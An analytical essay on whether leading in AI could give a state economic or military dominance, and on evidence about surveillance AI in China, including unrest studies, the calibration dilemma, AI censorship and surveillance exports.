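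Segal, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while its model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to get technologies such as AI to its armed forces faster. An autocracy that can order its companies to cooperate might gain more military strength from the same models.

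How much influence an AI lead gives a country abroad depends on what alternatives other states have. Segal suggests that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or content rules, and a government that controlled such companies could do the same. The threat would have little effect if the weaker state could switch to a rival's model, or to an open-weight one that was nearly as good.

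How long an AI lead has to last depends on what a state wants to do with it. Six months might be plenty for a campaign of cyberattacks, but it is hardly enough to build a shipyard.

### How quickly a share of world output can grow

Suppose a country starts with a share *s* of world output and grows at a rate *g* each year, while the rest of the world grows at *h*. After *t* years its share is:

*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* / [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)^*t*]

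It reaches half of world output after ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years. The table starts from a share of 17%, close to China's at market exchange rates.

| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 82 | 197 |
| 10% | 3% | 24 | 58 |
| 30% | 3% | 7 | 16 |
| 30% | 25% | 40 | 96 |

China grew at about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology that already existed. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for that long, and no large economy has ever sustained 30% growth. The bottom row matters most for the argument about AI. A leader growing at 30% would still need 40 years to reach half of world output if the technology also let everyone else grow at 25%.

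A rival might also follow the leader's path after a delay. If it grows at 30% a year but starts half a year late, its output is about 88% (1.3^−0.5) of what it would have been without the delay, so an otherwise identical leader is 14% larger. That percentage gap stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate, so such a delay would not give the leader world dominance.

The same half-year delay would matter much more if economies grew faster. Davidson guesses that, soon after AGI, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. If output also doubled every year, the late starter's economy would be 29% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If output doubled every month, it would be one sixty-fourth the size.

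### Growth that speeds up

Davidson's argument is about this faster kind of growth. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. They can use their output to build more machines, but not to create more workers. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy expanded. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

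*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a related reason to expect acceleration. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI systems contribute about as much cognitive labour as humans, the combined research effort would grow much faster. They expect the effect to be strongest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and weaker where research depends on slow or expensive experiments.

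In the equation Davidson uses for his charts, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Its output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Take two countries that don't trade or copy from each other. The larger has twice the output of the smaller and so grows twice as fast, at 10% a year against 5% to begin with. Its share of their combined output would be:

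- 67% at the start,
- 75% after five years,
- 92% after nine years,
- 99% after nine years and eleven months.

The equation gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before shortages of energy, materials or new inventions slow growth. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires output to be doubling every couple of years before that happens.

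A delay also has a different effect here than under steady 30% growth. If two otherwise equal countries follow this path, one half a year behind the other, the leader is 5% larger ten years before its equation breaks down, 50% larger one year before, and about six times as large five weeks before. People who think a lead of a few months could decide everything usually assume growth like this, while those who think it would hardly matter tend to assume steadier growth.

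#### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then accounts for trade. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely among themselves. In that case, the leader would have to be a country or bloc that already produces more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies together do.

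Davidson also thinks the United States could reach that point alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold. The calculation makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. One country's experience is weak evidence for the figure.

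No country can make advanced chips on its own. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves everyone's share unchanged. But the leader might be hit harder. If it had 60% of world output and lost two-thirds of it while the others lost only one-third of theirs, its share would drop to 43% and it would no longer be on course to outgrow them. Davidson thinks it more plausible that the leader would separate gradually or get a trade deal on its own terms, because everyone would know it could manage without a deal.

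#### Copying

Davidson's biggest doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying it. He notes that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build when it announced the model with a graph of how performance improved as o1 spent longer on a problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers can train their own models on the answers of any model they pay to use, and engineers can take a robot apart. To prevent such copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales worldwide, and foreign competitors might take those customers.

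A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would mostly end once AI systems did the research, since no human would know the secrets. The reader thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if others didn't attack it or impose a severe trade embargo. This is a good answer to the worry about spies, but competitors can still study exported products without knowing anyone's secrets.

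Davidson thinks a country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

#### Who would do the outgrowing

The United States and its allies are the coalition best placed to do all this, and Davidson thinks they would most likely do it by extending today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. On current shares of output, the argument therefore favours the democracies. A bloc led by China would first have to pass 50% of world output itself. V-Dem put the share of all autocracies at 46% in 2022, but that figure counts India, and these countries don't act together. Davidson does think China could pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if building the most advanced systems required a huge industrial effort.

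He also considers a case in which a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The group would have enough control over American companies to block copying. The leading country would then be an autocracy, although power would not have moved between countries.

Even then, economic dominance might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming the resources of space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the remaining solar energy could keep its lead permanently. Davidson calls the whole essay tentative, and this is its most speculative part.

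### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. They ask whether the process has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more chips or staff. This requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

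1. *How much research improves algorithms.* The compute needed for a given result has been falling about threefold a year, while the inputs to research have been growing about threefold. A 1% increase in research effort therefore goes with about a 1% gain in efficiency, which gives a value of 1.
2. *How much better algorithms improve models.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.
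3. *How much better models increase research effort.* Nobody has measured this properly.

Progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI researchers about 15% more productive (1/6.5, or about 0.15), but the actual gain per point is unknown.

The only available estimate is crude and relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all, to the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over that period.

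Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors say in a note published by METR (2026), which tests frontier models, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

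AI progress can continue even with a value below 1, because developers are still adding chips quickly. The calculation also leaves out any acceleration from AI revenue paying for more chips. A value below 1 is compatible with Davidson's argument, since his feedback runs through factories and robots as well as software. When Cunningham and colleagues include feedback from the wider economy in their model, they add its strength to that of the software loop, so the wider economy would have to supply the missing 0.4 to reach 1.

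There is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If one country got that boost every three years and the rest of the world got nothing, it would take about 600 years to go from 17% of world output to half. The times in the table would apply only if AI's effects became far larger than these executives expect.

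AI might also accelerate in only some fields. Cunningham and his co-authors think that rapid self-improvement is more likely, at least at first, in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A state could then gain a large advantage in cyberwarfare, which relies on the same skills, and might pull ahead militarily while its national output barely changed. They warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between companies or states.

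Their evidence on algorithms also bears on export controls, because a country short of chips may not get the full threefold yearly gain in efficiency. They cite research by Gundlach and others suggesting that better algorithms make large training runs about 2.5 times more efficient each year, but small ones only about 1.5 times. At the lower rate, two years of progress would cut the compute needed to a little under half, instead of to a ninth. Copying the leader's methods would then help a country less if it couldn't also get the chips.

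Democracies may have more trouble than autocracies building data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. An autocracy could more easily ignore such opposition, though that wouldn't help it obtain chips.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it through its whole economy fastest, wherever it was invented. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving for a long time and are useful in most industries. Spreading one takes decades and depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular workplaces. Ding therefore disputes the idea that power goes to whoever leads in the newest technology.

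The older theory is about "leading sectors". It holds that a country rises by dominating important new industries and earning monopoly profits from them. Ding tests the two theories against each other in three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarise in a set of reviews:

- In the first, Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machines and the factory system spread quickly as a result.
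- In the second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. Ding gives even more weight to American manufacturing methods and the spread of machine tools, which he thinks produced the American productivity surge of the late nineteenth century.
- In the third, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the expected Japanese overtaking never came.

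Chang Che of the New Yorker, whom Princeton University Press quotes on its page for the book, says American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the four industries that people credit with making America the leading economy.

Electricity also shows why diffusion can be slow. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power for machinery in American factories until about 1920. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings so that each machine could have its own motor.

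If AI follows this pattern, having a better model for a year or two would matter little for national power. Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI, because it has stronger software engineering skills and its companies use digital technology more. But under his theory, China could gain more from AI if Chinese industry adopted it faster than American industry did, even if American companies kept inventing first.

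The theory has weaknesses as a guide to the future. Daniel Drezner, a reviewer, objects that it explains past shifts but can't be used to identify the next general-purpose technology in advance. He also finds the book devoid of politics, since Ding says little about who loses from a new technology and might try to stop it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions help technology spread, rather than infer them from the countries where it spread. They also ask whether democracies and autocracies respond differently to new technology, a question the book doesn't answer.

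David Kang, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States but that China is. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to overtake it economically. Japan's failure to do so is therefore weaker evidence for diffusion than it appears, and population would not hold China back in the same way.

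Ding claims less than some of his readers do. In a podcast published by ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, he says that his book is about how technology contributed to Britain's rise, supposing that technology drove it, and isn't an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. Countries have also become powerful through conquest, alliances or large populations, and a large military advantage from AI could matter long before AI spreads through the economy.

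### Could AI spread faster?

The main reply to Ding is that AI may not need decades to spread. An electric motor required new buildings and wiring, while a company can start using a new model over the internet the day it comes out. AI might also do much of the adapting itself by writing software and training staff, which used to take a generation of engineers. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies by replacing workers so fast that its self-replication drives its spread. A country short of engineers could then use AI instead, and the skills Ding measures would matter less.

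They pose this as a question, and the survey of executives suggests that the answer so far is no. Even when software is available instantly, a hospital can take years to change its procedures, and a regulator can take years to approve the software's use. Building robots is also slower than copying software. The comparison with electricity would be weakest if AI could run whole businesses, because a new company built around AI could replace an old one that was slow to change.

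Governments outside the two leading AI powers have an interest in which view is right. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope that using AI well will matter at least as much as inventing it. He thinks they may never catch up if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly and still need huge amounts of computing power.

However, faster diffusion would help the leader pull ahead only if AI spread quickly at home and slowly abroad. If it spread everywhere within a few years, all economies might grow quickly and their shares of world output might hardly change. To slow the spread abroad, the leader's government would have to stop its AI companies from selling their best products to most of the world, and those sales help pay for the next models.

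## Evidence from Chinese localities: does surveillance AI prevent unrest?

Chinese police have been buying facial recognition since at least 2013. The most detailed study of its effects on unrest, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), tests whether the technology helps the authorities suppress unrest and whether police demand for it makes Chinese AI companies more innovative. If both are true, buying AI for repression could help a dictatorship stay ahead in AI, which could in turn help it repress.

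### The records

The unrest data come from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 incidents of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about one in four were protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. The average prefecture (the level of government below a province) had 2.4 incidents every three months, but a few had far more.

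Because China censors its news, the database might miss the most sensitive incidents. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that event counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar. They also get similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

To measure purchases, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. This section calls these purchases "police AI", though the buyers also include border control and some "smart city" offices.

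Chinese companies must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The economists used these registrations to count each company's products and trained a neural network to sort them by intended customer. The network was right about 72% of the time, so the split between government and commercial software is approximate.

### What police buy after unrest

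Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 extra incidents, preceded a rise in purchases of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of an extra contract. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

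Something else could have caused both the unrest and the police purchases of AI. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes over land and more money for its police. The authors adjust for local output, population and government revenue, but they can't adjust for everything. They therefore also use the weather as an instrumental variable, since it affects unrest but gives the police no direct reason to buy AI. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest is probably the reason.

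Weather alone is a poor predictor of unrest, because on most days nobody is planning any. The study therefore combined 18 weather measures with a record of whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. It used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to choose among the possible combinations. The top predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere.

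With this method, the effect on purchases rises to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the figure depends on how the computer randomly divides the data. Over 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the estimate that doesn't use weather. Bad weather could also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy, but adjusting for income and revenue hardly changes the estimate.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs. If this continued, a regime would depend less on patrol officers, who might refuse to act against a crowd.

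### What happens to unrest afterwards

Police buy the most AI where they have the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead ask whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it in prefectures that already have more police AI. Leaving out the adjustments for local conditions, their equation is:

unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (AI × weather)

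"AI" is the total that local police had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather measures predict. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. If *β*₃ is negative, police AI weakens the effect of the weather.

In their first version, *β*₂ is 0.92 and *β*₃ is −0.23. When the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI. Where the police have one standard deviation more AI, it rises by 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction is more than half where police have bought a lot of both AI and cameras. Cameras without AI have no detectable effect.

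The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The authors ran the test with four sets of adjustments, and *β*₃ is significant at the 5% level in two of them and only at the 10% level in the other two. Beraja was more confident when he told MIT's news office that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*).

Local governments that buy a lot of AI may also be better run, and people may protest less for that reason. To check this, the authors repeated the test with facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks. If good government explained the result, these purchases should also be associated with smaller surges of unrest. The estimate was much closer to zero, at −0.04, and not statistically significant. This supports the authors' explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the police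 estimate is imprecise. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Other checks also support the conclusion that police AI helps prevent unrest. Past unrest did not reduce the effect of the weather on later unrest in the way police AI did, and adjusting for police hiring left the result almost unchanged.

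When the weather is average, the equation links one standard deviation more police AI to only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter. The study is therefore evidence that police AI limits surges in unrest, but little evidence that it lowers the usual level. The true effect on that level could be larger than this estimate, since police buy AI where they expect trouble.

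### From police contracts to better software

The second half of the study examines the companies that received police contracts. Beraja and colleagues call a contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. That percentage seems to be relative to the roughly 22 products the average company had registered before its contract, not to a normal two years' output. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers.

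Police contracts bring in money, as ordinary sales do, but they may also give a company access to large amounts of government data, which it can use to train software for other customers. To separate this benefit from the general benefits of government work, the authors compared companies that had police contracts with ones that won contracts from other public bodies in equally restive places. The companies with police contracts still produced more, but the difference was not statistically significant in one version of the comparison that adjusted for company and contract size.

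Police contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would begin to export, an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Exporting remained rare, with only 176 export deals found among all 7,837 companies.

"AI-tocracy" infers a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI helps them control later unrest, and the contracts help companies develop better AI for the police to buy. The title refers to the result, in which a secure regime and a strong AI industry support each other. Autocracies are commonly thought to hold back innovation, partly because inventors fear that the state will take what they build, and this would be an exception.

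The study doesn't test the last link, which is whether police who buy the newer software suppress more unrest than they did with the old. The loop might also slow down, because police who prevented unrest would have less reason to buy more AI. A count of registered products is a weak measure of their importance, and the authors accept that most are small inventions. They also could not check whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

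### From local unrest to the survival of a regime

Beraja and colleagues claim that AI provides part of the Chinese state's coercive power, and that repression has contributed to China's rise in AI. They explicitly do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its AI innovation mainly to repression.

Even if these estimates are right, the effect on a regime's survival could be small. About a fifth of the ousted dictators in Svolik's count fell to popular uprisings or public pressure to democratize. If AI made such exits a quarter less frequent and changed nothing else, a regime with a 5% yearly risk of breakdown would have a risk of about 4.7%, and its half-life would rise from 13.5 years to a little over 14. Cutting those exits by half would raise it to about 15. This calculation leaves out coups that protests would have set off, and it assumes AI works as well against a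 revolution as against a boycott threat in one prefecture.

That second assumption is doubtful. Most local unrest in China does not threaten the Communist Party, and some of it may be useful. The paper cites an argument that reports of local unrest help the central government learn what its local officials are doing. If so, a police chief who used AI to keep his district quiet could leave Beijing less informed.

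The findings are also about an older technology. The unrest records stop in 2020 and the contracts in 2019, before large language models were in wide use. Facial recognition can identify someone in a crowd, but it can't read a million private messages and summarise the complaints in them.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can find opponents before they act. Any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold, and choosing it creates what they call the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". If the authorities set the threshold low, they catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who may turn against them. If they set it high, they miss people who are organising against them.

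The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 protest organisers, and a system detects 90% of them while giving a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser.

If *b* is the share of organisers in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of flags that are correct is *db* / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]. The table applies this to the same city, with invented settings:

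| System | Organisers found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (*d* = 99%, *f* = 5%) | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle threshold (*d* = 90%, *f* = 1%) | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High threshold (*d* = 50%, *f* = 0.1%) | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| Better model (*d* = 90%, *f* = 0.01%) | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

How much false alarms hurt a regime depends on what it does to the people it flags. The public would notice if it jailed 10,000 innocent people in one city, but might not notice if it limited the reach of their posts.

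How much these errors matter to a regime also depends on whom they affect. According to *The party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), a police platform that helped select Uyghurs for arrest in Xinjiang wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. The government evidently thought it could tolerate those errors. The dilemma is much harder for a regime when its mistakes affect people whose support it needs.

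### The 2022 protests

China's "zero-Covid" policy did affect such people. A phone-based health code rated each person green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people who went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

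In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using any forbidden words. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that the movement grew over months despite extensive censorship. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid rules.

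Anastasopoulos and Lian call this sequence "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control, provokes a backlash and then loosens abruptly. The episode has weaknesses as evidence about AI. The health code was meant to control infection, not to predict dissent, and the lockdowns might have caused the same anger if officials had enforced them with paper passes. They also say that the policy was under economic and administrative strain in addition to the backlash.

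The protests do show that China's surveillance could not prevent a large movement with a shared grievance. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, whose weather test concerns whether unrest breaks out in one prefecture and not another. When people are angry everywhere at once, opponents are no longer rare. If 100,000 of the million people in the example were ready to protest, the system with the middle threshold would flag 90,000 of them and only 9,000 others. About nine in ten flags would be correct, but the police would have 99,000 people to deal with.

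Surveillance was more useful to the authorities after the protests than before them. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that identifying people who have already protested is easier than predicting who will. Identifying protesters may also deter a second protest, but it happens too late to prevent the first.

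The Chinese government survived by giving up the policy that people hated. In Iran, protests spread to all 31 provinces in January 2026, despite AI cameras that the state had installed to catch women without headscarves. The Iranian regime also survived, but Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute this to extreme violence, which still required men willing to shoot and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

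### Whether better models would help

Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can shift the dilemma but never remove it, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They are right about perfection, but a regime doesn't need it. In the last row of the table, the police have 190 people to investigate, nearly half of them organisers, which is a manageable number for a city force.

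A language model could shorten the list in a similar way by reading the files of everyone a cruder system had flagged. If it cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the organisers, the original list of about 10,000 would shrink to 81 organisers and 100 innocent people. This assumes that the two systems make different mistakes. If both treated an interest in labour law as suspicious, the second check would clear far fewer innocent people.

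The other two obstacles the paper describes don't depend on rarity. Once people know what the authorities are looking for, they leave their phones at home or use code words, so a model trained on past dissidents misses new ones. Better models could learn the new code words faster, but they can't analyse conversations that no device recorded. Officials also still have reason to falsify the data, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and inventing threats when their superiors demand vigilance.

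A model may also fail to predict a protest because many people decide to join only when they see a crowd outside. Their messages from the previous week would not reveal a plan.

Surveillance can still deter people if they believe it works better than it does. In the University of Georgia paper *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos calls this a bluff and says AI's real power for authoritarian leaders often lies in it. The bluff can fail once people see the system make mistakes. *AI-tocracy* found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which is slight evidence against his view because people can see cameras but not the software behind them. However, people who know that police use facial recognition may fear a camera more.

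### Language models in policing and censorship

Chinese authorities are already adding language models to these systems. Ryan and colleagues studied procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and state media, and found that many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. The city of Hangzhou added a DeepSeek model to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city and is connected to policing.

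These announcements show what officials have bought or say they are using, but not how well it works. Ryan and colleagues think that such networks are still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI, and that its main value is probably in handling large amounts of data and helping the authorities act quickly, for example against a protest that has just begun. No one has yet tested whether language models reduce unrest, as *AI-tocracy* did for facial recognition.

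AI can also help the state supervise its own officials. In Shanghai, prosecutors use a system that recommends sentences. If it recommends prosecution or prison and the prosecutor wants to be more lenient, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form. This could make it harder for a sympathetic prosecutor to drop a case quietly. It can hardly make courts much more likely to convict, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

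Censorship is further along in its use of AI, which now does much of the censoring by scanning huge volumes of posts and deleting banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring what their users publish, which has created a market for cheap censorship tools. Tencent and Baidu sell smaller companies tools that check images, audio and video as well as text. Tencent's can also monitor group chats on workplace platforms.

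Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded speech and changes in what is politically sensitive. Companies also need people who can read minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial models are weak in these languages because the market is small, so the state is paying for models that can monitor communication in them. Ryan and colleagues expect human reviewers to have less to do as the technology advances. Censorship would then depend on fewer people, and it could reach conversations that are now too numerous or too obscure for anyone to check.

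### Censored training data

Censorship may also damage the AI that censors and police rely on. A model trained on little criticism of the government might be bad at recognising it. Under a Chinese national standard for public generative AI services, developers should exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Developers who follow it could lose a lot of harmless text along with the forbidden material, including much of what people write when angry with officials.

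*Automating Autocracy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, examines this problem through experiments on commercial AI systems, open-source language models and training data. It concludes that authoritarian politics both enhances and constrains the usefulness of AI for repression. Censorship could make AI more useful, for instance, because every deleted post is a labelled example of what the state wants to remove. Platforms that keep their deleted posts could use them to train a censorship model that does not interact with the public. Criticism that people were too frightened to write down would be missing from these archives and is harder to replace.

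## Cross-country evidence: who buys surveillance AI and what follows

*AI-tocracy* found that police contracts made Chinese facial-recognition companies more likely to export. If these companies sell to other governments, China could help dictators abroad stay in power without sending troops. It might also help elected leaders become dictators. The evidence for the first effect is better, but neither is proven.

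### Counting the deals

Customs services have no category for AI, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built their own record of who sells surveillance AI to whom. They used software to search the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, for the buyer, seller and year of each deal. Research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

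The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in Feldstein's report, which raised the total to 1,377. Because the companies in a report about surveillance states might be unrepresentative, they also went through 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. The April 2025 version of the study covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

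Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. China was the largest exporter, but it made only 15% of the sales.

The list covers a wide range of products, including a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos and security equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. It also counts sales to private companies, because many of them are government subcontractors. Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a few cameras may count as much as a system for a whole city.

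### Who buys, and from whom

China might sell a country more surveillance AI simply because it sells that country more of everything. To allow for this, the study also uses trade in 16 customs categories related to frontier technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. It asks only whether two countries traded at all, since counts of press releases and customs values measure different things. Leaving out adjustments for factors such as distance and the size of each economy, the equation is:

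trade link = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × China + *β*₂ × AI + *β*₃ × (China × AI)

"China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the product is surveillance AI. In a made-up example, China sells surveillance AI to 60% of countries and other frontier technology to 80%, while a rival sells surveillance AI to 30% and other frontier technology to 70%. China leads by 30 percentage points in surveillance AI and by 10 in other technology, so *β*₃, its extra advantage in AI, is 20 points.

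The same method can be used to compare buyers. Beraja and colleagues call countries with a Polity score of 7 or more mature democracies and the rest "autocracies and weak democracies". The second group, called "less democratic countries" here, includes some that Polity would class as democracies. Each figure in the table is the difference for AI minus the same difference for other frontier technologies.

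| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a surveillance AI link | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| China as a seller, against other countries on average | 47 points | 42 to 53 |
| China as a seller, against the United States | 17 points | 9 to 26 |
| Less democratic countries as buyers, against mature democracies | 3 points | 2 to 5 |
| China's sales to less democratic countries, against its sales to mature democracies | 22 points | 2 to 42 |
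| American sales to less democratic countries, against American sales to mature democracies | −1.5 points | −17 to 14 |

China's 47-point advantage is so large mainly because most countries export hardly any surveillance AI. Its advantage over the United States is much smaller.

Less democratic countries were about 0.5 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given country, and 3.8 points less likely to buy other frontier technology. So they buy a lot of surveillance AI only relative to how little other frontier technology they import. They also make fewer deals, with an average of 8.5 per country against 18.2 for mature democracies, which tend to be richer.

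Chinese companies were the sellers in about a quarter of the average less democratic country's surveillance AI deals, compared with 9% for the average mature democracy. Rulers of less democratic countries could evidently buy the technology from non-Chinese companies too.

In these data, China tilts towards less democratic buyers, but the size of the tilt is very uncertain. The contrast with the United States is clearer. In a single regression covering both exporters, China's tilt is 32 points larger than the American one, with a range from 12 to 53.

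Chinese foreign aid doesn't explain the tilt, and American companies' policies against some of these sales apparently don't either. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had such policies, and the first, Microsoft's, dates from 2018. In deals made before then, American companies already favoured mature democracies and China's tilt was 17 points, though this is significant only at the 10% level. The authors could not test whether Beijing subsidises sales to autocracies or whether Chinese products are better suited to repression.

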